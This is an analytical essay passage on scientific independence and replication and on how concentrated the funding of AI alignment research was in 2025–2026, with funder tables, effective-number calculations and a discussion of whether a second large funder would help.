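Alexander Petersen and colleagues argued that longer reference lists distort the score. Suppose reference lists grow longer, and two of the six people who cited only the new paper now also cite one of its sources for completeness. Then a and b are both 4 and the score falls to zero, although the paper is no less original. Petersen and colleagues also argued that the relationship between team size and disruption is very small after accounting for such problems.

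The measure concerns how new a paper looks, not whether several teams could fail for the same reason. Sixty researchers can form three teams of 20 or 20 teams of three. The second arrangement gives the field more separate attempts only if the teams work independently. If the same senior scientist plans the work of ten of the small teams, one person's error can affect all ten.

### Many papers from the same few authors

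James Evans also worked on the only study here that measures independence directly and compares it with whether results are right. For *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019), Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans collected 51,292 published claims that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a human gene. They checked them against a large set of experiments in which robots had exposed human cells to thousands of drugs. They counted a claim as replicated if the experiments showed an effect in the same direction, so random guessing would succeed about half the time.

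Most claims came from a single paper, and about 60% of these replicated where the robots' results held across different conditions. For claims with many supporting papers, the replication rate was 45.5% above chance. Support was weaker evidence when it came from connected researchers. Two papers on the same claim disagreed 11% of the time if they had no author in common and 1% if they did.

For 2,493 claims supported by more than one paper, Danchev and colleagues calculated how likely two papers on a claim were to have separate authors, different methods and different references. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few authors write many of the papers about a claim. The odds of replication (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were about six times higher for claims whose papers overlapped least in authors than for those whose papers overlapped most.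 If a claim with the most overlap had a 50% chance of replicating, one with the least would have a chance of about 86%. The difference in odds was about the same when claims were compared by overlap in methods. The odds for the most centralised claims were about a third of those for the least centralised.

An earlier version, *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018), put all these measures into one statistical model. Centralisation and the amount of support then explained nearly everything the separate measures of independence had explained. The paper also found that a claim with many supporting papers, all from a centralised community, was no more likely to replicate than a claim from one paper, so counting papers greatly overstates the evidence when a few people write most of them.

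The weakness is that causation may also run the other way. Scientists elsewhere might take up a result because it looks solid and leave a doubtful one to the group that first published it. Danchev and colleagues' data suggest this happens to some extent. The first papers on claims that later gained strong support replicated 72% of the time, so those claims were already better than average before anyone else tested them. Independence may still have helped, but the odds ratios probably overstate how much a funder would gain by breaking up a centralised community.

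The title of the earlier version also goes further than the evidence. Danchev and colleagues measured overlap in authorship, not the size of budgets or instruments, and they accept that some research, such as the search for gravitational waves, needs one enormous collaboration.

A large collaboration can build independence into its work. Wu and O'Connor describe how the Event Horizon Telescope project did this when it produced its pictures of a black hole. Four teams worked in isolation, each with a different method for turning the telescope data into an image. They practised on test data, made images from the real observations, and only then met to compare them. The images were similar, which was much better evidence than if the teams had seen one another's work. All four teams used the same observations, though, so the comparison protected them from errors in the analysis but not from a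 fault in the data.

The organisers of "many labs" projects similarly have several groups test one hypothesis separately before pooling their results. Neither arrangement produces new theories, so both show that a funder can increase independence without increasing novelty.

### Proposals that Wu and O'Connor think could work

Wu and O'Connor mainly propose that funders coordinate which topics they fund. Most of the money would go to the most promising approaches, and smaller amounts would always go to less promising ones. Where a field has several funders, one could fund a different approach when the others all back the same one. Funders would also compensate scientists who take on unpopular work, because those scientists are less likely to make a discovery and get credit for it.

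This is practical where a few public agencies provide most of the money. It would reach much less of the research that companies pay for, and Wu and O'Connor note that businesses fund 72% of research and development in the United States. Coordination also reduces independence, a problem they only partly address. If one committee decides which approaches count as different, its mistakes affect the whole field. It might fund eight approaches that look distinct without noticing that all eight depend on the same assumption. Several funders choosing separately would waste some money on duplicates but would be less likely to all make that mistake. Using a lottery where experts disagree, as Wu and O'Connor suggest, would make the committee's judgement matter less.

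They would also require companies to share more of their research. Companies might do less research if competitors could read the results immediately, so a government could let them keep results private for a fixed period, or rely on patents to protect them. Sharing would mainly help outsiders learn from evidence they can't see now. It would not necessarily make research more varied, since in the simulations secrecy keeps the outsiders exploring for longer.

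Wu and O'Connor's third proposal is to increase demographic diversity among scientists and to promote the work of scholars whom others tend to ignore. In the simulations, the ignored group reaches the right answer more often, so the rest of the community would gain by listening to it. They add that people with different backgrounds may think of hypotheses that others would miss, a benefit the simplest models leave out because they start with a fixed list of options. They also cite interviews at a mostly white American institution in which academics of colour said colleagues dismissed their topics and methods.

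The case for fairness does not depend on these models, and Wu and O'Connor see little risk in the proposal. It is less certain how much independence the proposal would add. Two researchers of different sexes and nationalities who trained in the same laboratory may make the same technical mistakes. Someone could study this by comparing the methods and assumptions of projects funded before and after the British and German lotteries were introduced, since more women or non-white scholars received grants afterwards.

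### Proposals they reject

Wu and O'Connor oppose making scientists communicate less in general, although Zollman's simulations seem to support it. Scientists want to share their work and have many ways to do it, even if funders cut travel money and journals publish more slowly. Wu and O'Connor also think the harm from slower learning would outweigh the benefit. They make an exception for temporary isolation, such as the telescope teams used, where everyone knows when it will end.

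They also reject preserving prejudice, even though it prolongs exploration in the models, because it wrongs the people others ignore. Encouraging stubbornness or confirmation bias seems less unjust to them, but still unwise. Funders would find it hard to adjust people's psychology by the right amount, and stubborn scientists can harm public trust when they reject a well-supported consensus.

Medical ethics sets another limit, because doctors should enrol patients in a trial only when it is really uncertain which treatment is better. When doctors disagree, a funder can pay different groups to test the treatments they prefer. But it may be wrong to test a treatment on patients if hardly anyone believes in it, even though the results would be informative.

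People with a stake in the answer can also fund a variety of approaches. Wu and O'Connor give the example of tobacco companies, which funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. A company can do this without corrupting anyone, by finding scientists whose honest methods happen to give convenient results and funding only them. The field would then keep more approaches alive, but the company would have chosen which ones.

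## Who pays for alignment research and how independent the money is

Wu and O'Connor want funders to coordinate so that they don't all back the same approach. In alignment research, one organisation directs more grant money than all the other large private funders combined, so the variety of approaches in the field depends heavily on what it funds.

### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through the foundation Good Ventures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping organisations start and grow). It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August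 alone.

Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who earlier helped start DeepMind's work on language models. That is slightly more than the $157 million Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a website where people post proposals and donors choose which to fund. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public information.

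| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
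| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | 10 | Yes |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Yes |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's board chair, Taylor, expects it to invest at least $1 billion in a year, but this also covers research on diseases and the effects of AI on jobs. The programme closest to alignment is AI resilience, which the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs. In June 2026, Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants. Keeping models under human control is one of the programme's four subjects, alongside pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.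 By November the foundation hadn't published a list of those grants, so alignment researchers may be getting much less than $250 million from the foundation.

Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses on Europe and Asia. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grants for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Moskovitz.

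Only six of the 13 funders take applications on any subject within AI safety, and they expect to give $142 million in 2026, or about 8% of the total. The others choose projects themselves or invite proposals on particular subjects. Coefficient does both, and also runs an open call for founders of new organisations. A researcher with an unusual idea can therefore apply for only a small part of the money. To get any of the rest, the researcher needs an idea that fits a subject a funder has chosen, or a funder who notices the idea without an application.

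### How many funders is that?

In 2025 Coefficient gave 72% of the $566 million in the table. Its squared share is 0.522, and the squared shares of all the others add up to only 0.019. The effective number of funders was therefore

1 / (0.522 + 0.019) ≈ 1.85

For 2026 Coefficient's expected share is 54% of $1,852 million, and the same calculation gives

1 / (0.292 + 0.038) ≈ 3.03

So the money in 2025 was more concentrated than if two equal funders had supplied it, and in 2026 it is about as concentrated as if three had. Coefficient more than doubled its giving between the two years, but the other funders' combined giving rose from $157 million to $852 million. Some of that increase may not be real, because Manifund has no 2025 figure for Astralis. Even if Astralis gave all of its first $30 million in 2025, the effective number for that year would only rise to about 2.0.

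The 2026 figure also depends heavily on two guesses. If the OpenAI Foundation gives $130 million and Longview gives the same as in 2025, the effective number falls to 2.4. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that includes its giving to animal welfare and other causes.

New small funds hardly affect this measure. With Coefficient at 54%, the effective number could not exceed 3.4 even if thousands of donors shared the rest. But a small fund may be the only one to support a neglected idea. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Lightcone's parent organisation runs, supports work on AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, a problem that few agendas in the Shallow Review address. Its first round awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. If the fund closed, this research might lose some of its best chances of support.

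### One donor behind two funds

The table lists the organisations that direct money, and some of them share donors. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, Tallinn funded $34 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz funded $29 million. Moving Moskovitz's $29 million to Coefficient's row lowers the effective number of funders from 3.03 to 2.89. Moskovitz and Tallinn are also among the donors to Lightcone Commons, but accounting for that barely changes the number further.

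The change is small because Coefficient was already so large, but it matters more to a group that Coefficient has turned down. Moskovitz, who funds Coefficient, also provided 46% of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, so the fund is a less separate source than such a group might assume. If he lost his fortune, both sources would shrink.

The group would still get a separate judgement. Twelve part-time recommenders evaluated proposals for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and they may see merit in something that Coefficient's staff dismissed. Several donors can also rely on one judge. In 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors have separate fortunes, but a mistake by Coefficient's staff could affect all their grants. The number of donors is therefore a measure of the field's exposure to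 a financial shock, but a poorer guide to its exposure to a mistaken idea than the number of judges.

The totals also count some grant money twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot gives small grants to people entering the field. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the totals much.

### Governments and companies

The table omits governments, although some now fund alignment research directly. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the United States, two government agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on subjects such as interpretability and AI control. Both programs are small compared with Coefficient, but government institutes also employ their own researchers, whose salaries don't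 appear in lists of grants.

AI companies probably spend far more than these programmes, though none of the leading ones seems to publish a safety budget. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The incomplete count described earlier includes about 373 full-time safety staff at four companies. If each cost $1 million a year, which may be low for people with these skills, staff alone would cost around $370 million, close to what Coefficient gave in 2025. Spending on computing would add to that.

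Companies also support outside researchers. Nvidia has promised computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its own service for safety research on models whose parameters anyone can download. Both pay for experiments on existing models but are of little use to a theorist who mainly needs a salary.

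Adding companies and governments would raise the effective number of funders, but it wouldn't help most independent researchers, because company teams spend their budgets on their own staff.

### Would two large funders be better than one?

An adviser to wealthy donors wrote on a forum for effective altruists that it would be better to have two separate organisations of Coefficient's present size in 2027 than one Coefficient twice as big. If every other funder in the table gave the same as in 2026, the effective number of funders would be about 3.8 with two organisations and 2.0 with one.

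The adviser worries most about organisations that get most of their budget from one funder, because a single uncertain decision by one of the funder's employees can close them. Grantees know this and adapt. The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Such a plan may change before any funder has rejected it, so records of grants and refusals would not show the effect.

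A second large funder could also step in when the first is wrong, or when a scandal or market crash cuts off its money, so the field would be less exposed to one organisation's blind spots. The adviser thinks it is easier to hedge against mistakes by having several organisations than by having varied views within one, because colleagues in the same office tend to influence one another. Different funders might also suit different sizes of grant, since a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant need different amounts of checking.

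The adviser has a financial interest in the conclusion. They run a firm that advises major donors and a global health fund that could grow if donors spread their money more widely. They disclose this and ask readers to discount the argument accordingly. They want Coefficient to have peers but don't want it to shrink.

The most immediate objection to a second funder like Coefficient is that there may not be enough people to run it. One of Coefficient's grantmakers guessed in late 2025 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluated AI safety grants. A new foundation would probably hire some of them away from existing funders, leaving the field with two understaffed funders. Newcomers could learn the job, but some of their early grants would be worse.

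The new foundation might also add little variety if it hired from the same small group of people who already work for several funders. JueYan Zhang, who runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Coefficient until 2025, both sit on an advisory board for Schmidt Sciences' safety programme. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. These people may disagree about a lot, but two funders who consult the same experts are less independent than they would seem from their separate finances. The adviser replies that many capable people work outside this group. That is surely true, but a biologist or an aid official would need time to learn enough about alignment to judge proposals.

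Two organisations also lose some advantages of scale. They need two sets of lawyers and managers, and they may investigate the same proposal twice or both fund it without realising. These costs are probably small next to grants of tens of millions of dollars.

### The risk of funding something harmful

The most serious objection is that a harmful project needs only one funder to say yes. Philosophers call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". When several people can each act alone, the most optimistic one decides what happens. In AI safety, a project that promises to make models safer might also make them more capable, and it could still get funded if all but one funder saw the danger.

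If funders judge projects independently, we can calculate the chance that at least one approves a project in the same way as the chance that at least one of several independent approaches succeeds. Suppose each funder has a 50% chance of approving a certain good but unusual project and a 5% chance of approving a harmful one.

| Number of funders | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
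|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 4 | 94% | 19% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

A second funder adds 25 percentage points to the good project's chance of being funded and about five to the harmful one's. A fifth funder adds three points for the good project and four for the harmful one. With these numbers, a few funders seem better than one or ten, unless the harm from the harmful project would far outweigh the benefit of the good one. The adviser also argues for having only a few large funders.

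If all the funders hire similar people and trust the same experts, the second funder will usually agree with the first, so the table overstates both effects. This overlap weakens both the case for having more funders and the case against it.

Funders can reduce the danger by consulting each other, though they learn more if they share evidence and not just verdicts, as in Zollman's example of the marbles. In 2026 the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds asked nine outside groups for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposals whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Three of the four groups it has named are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR.AI. Their experience should help them notice dangers, but they may share assumptions with the people they assess.

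### Why Coefficient is growing so quickly

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for its growth. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, so slow grants could come too late. The second is that it expects many new donors, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use large sums well. It therefore argues that money a group receives today is worth more than money that arrives in two years.

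A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. When the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman wanted to start an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million. It is also giving existing groups much more money. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years.

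Quick decisions may help unusual proposals. Reviewers in the medical school competition marked the most novel ideas down, and a single enthusiast with the authority to approve a grant can avoid averaging reviewers' scores. The approval rule also gives each of Coefficient's grantmakers more freedom, so their decisions may vary more than one would expect from a single organisation. But the grantmakers share managers and colleagues, and the same two donors ultimately provide most of their budgets.

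The growth shows how much funding can depend on one organisation's plans. In March 2026 Coefficient's chief executive warned in a letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September the technical, security and fieldbuilding portfolio alone was on track to nearly triple. The increase, about $650 million, is roughly four times what all the other funders in the table gave in 2025. If Coefficient withdrew just as suddenly, the others would have to more than double their giving to replace it.

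Coefficient Giving also increasingly starts projects itself. It identifies something it thinks should exist, looks for a founder and funds the new organisation. This can fill gaps that no applicant has noticed, and Coefficient says its best grants have often needed this kind of work. But it acknowledges in the same letter that a funder risks treating grantees like subcontractors for its own plan. A group that Coefficient designed is likely to share its idea of the problem, even if the group later finds other donors.

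According to the letter, Coefficient concluded early in 2025 that technical safety was mainly short of money and people, and no longer of useful research paradigms. If that is right, it makes sense to expand the existing approaches. Wentworth would say that the field still lacks good approaches to the hard problems, in which case much of the new money may expand work that doesn't address them. But Coefficient says it has no single theory of change and spreads its grants across different approaches, and the one to Tsimerman suggests that it will fund people from outside the field.

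Coefficient doesn't seem to want a monopoly either. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, sees plenty of room for other funders and doesn't expect Coefficient to become "overwhelmingly dominant" (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), although it is already close, with 54% of expected giving.

### Who can end the work, and who judges it

Researchers can depend on others for more than money. They also need someone to judge their work worth continuing, and many need to use models that belong to AI companies.

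| Structure | Who can end the work | Who judges it | Who controls access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large foundation (Coefficient Giving) | Its main donors or its staff | Its staff | AI companies |
| Separate recommenders (Survival and Flourishing Fund) | The donors behind the fund | Part-time recommenders | AI companies |
| Pooled fund with company money (Alignment Project) | The organisers, or large backers who withdraw | The organisers and their reviewers | AI companies, some of them backers |
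| Pooled fund that refuses company money (Astralis) | The fund's staff, as no donor dominates | The fund's staff | AI companies |
| Government institute | Ministers | Officials and the institute's researchers | AI companies, unless a law requires access |
| Company team | The company's executives | Managers and colleagues | The company itself |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund goes furthest in separating the people who choose grants from the donors. Besides its recommenders, around 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve faster grants. Any one of them can fund a project that the others think is hopeless. This protects projects well against shared opinions if the 40 people really think differently, but it doesn't protect them if the donors leave.

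Pooled funding may not last, either. In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. The fund gave out most of the money in 2024 and 2025, has announced no new grantees in 2026, and seems to be winding down. Funds without company money can close too. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, shut in August 2026. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, started with only about $1 million.

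Astralis accepts no money from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. The rule is strict, since AI staff may soon be among the field's largest donors, but it should make it easier for Astralis to fund criticism of a leading company. Astralis is also considering work on oversight of AI companies. When Coefficient invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it and Good Ventures normally give their shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that neither profits from them. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Pollard reports that he and his wife moved that stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. These measures reduce the temptation to protect an investment, but donors may still sympathize with people they know and have backed.

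The last column of the table hardly varies. A foundation can fund an interpretability group for ten years and still be unable to get it access to the internals of an unreleased model. In November 2026 OpenAI began admitting assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors get access that no grant could buy, but OpenAI chose the four groups for this first phase and provides the secure environment where they work. Assessors who hope to be invited back may hesitate to criticise the company, even if a foundation with no ties to OpenAI pays their salaries.

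Models with downloadable parameters are safer to rely on in this respect, because a company can't easily take back a copy that a researcher already has, though it can stop publishing new models. They suit research on how models behave in general, but they don't help someone who wants to know whether a company's upcoming system is safe.

### Money from Anthropic's founders and staff

Much larger sums may arrive soon. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that valuation. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the pledges aren't legally binding and that the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when.

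About half of Anthropic's staff also take part in a programme in which they pledge shares and the company adds more. One estimate put the employees' pledges at about $23 billion and the company's contribution at about $53 billion. Anthropic has separately set aside 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, for a Public Benefit Fund. It says the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly, and help workers who lose out from AI. Anthropic does its safety research in-house, so the fund may pay for little alignment work.

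If the seven founders gave 1% of their pledged $112 billion to alignment each year, that would be about $1.1 billion, more than Coefficient expects to give in 2026. Adding this to the table as a single new funder would raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 3.7. If the founders instead gave equal amounts through seven separate foundations, it would rise to 6.7.

The higher figure assumes that the founders are independent of each other, which is doubtful. Their fortunes depend on the same share price, which fell by 8.5% on its second day of trading. They also built a company on the belief that people can make advanced AI safe while developing it. Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum expect money from Anthropic to go towards technical research rather than campaigns to halt AI development. Donors could prove them wrong, but a group that wants to show that Anthropic's safety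 methods don't work would have good reason to look for another funder first.

The employees might add more variety than the founders. Well over 2,000 of them take part in the donation programme, and they could support projects that no foundation would fund. Many know the subject better than a professional grantmaker does. But busy people with new fortunes often ask for advice, and if most of these employees ask Coefficient or Longview, their donations will depend on the judgment of a few people.

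Many of the employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Donors can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them an immediate tax benefit but set no deadline for passing the money on to a charity. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have reason to want the money sooner, but a donor who has to choose quickly is more likely to follow someone else's list of recommendations.
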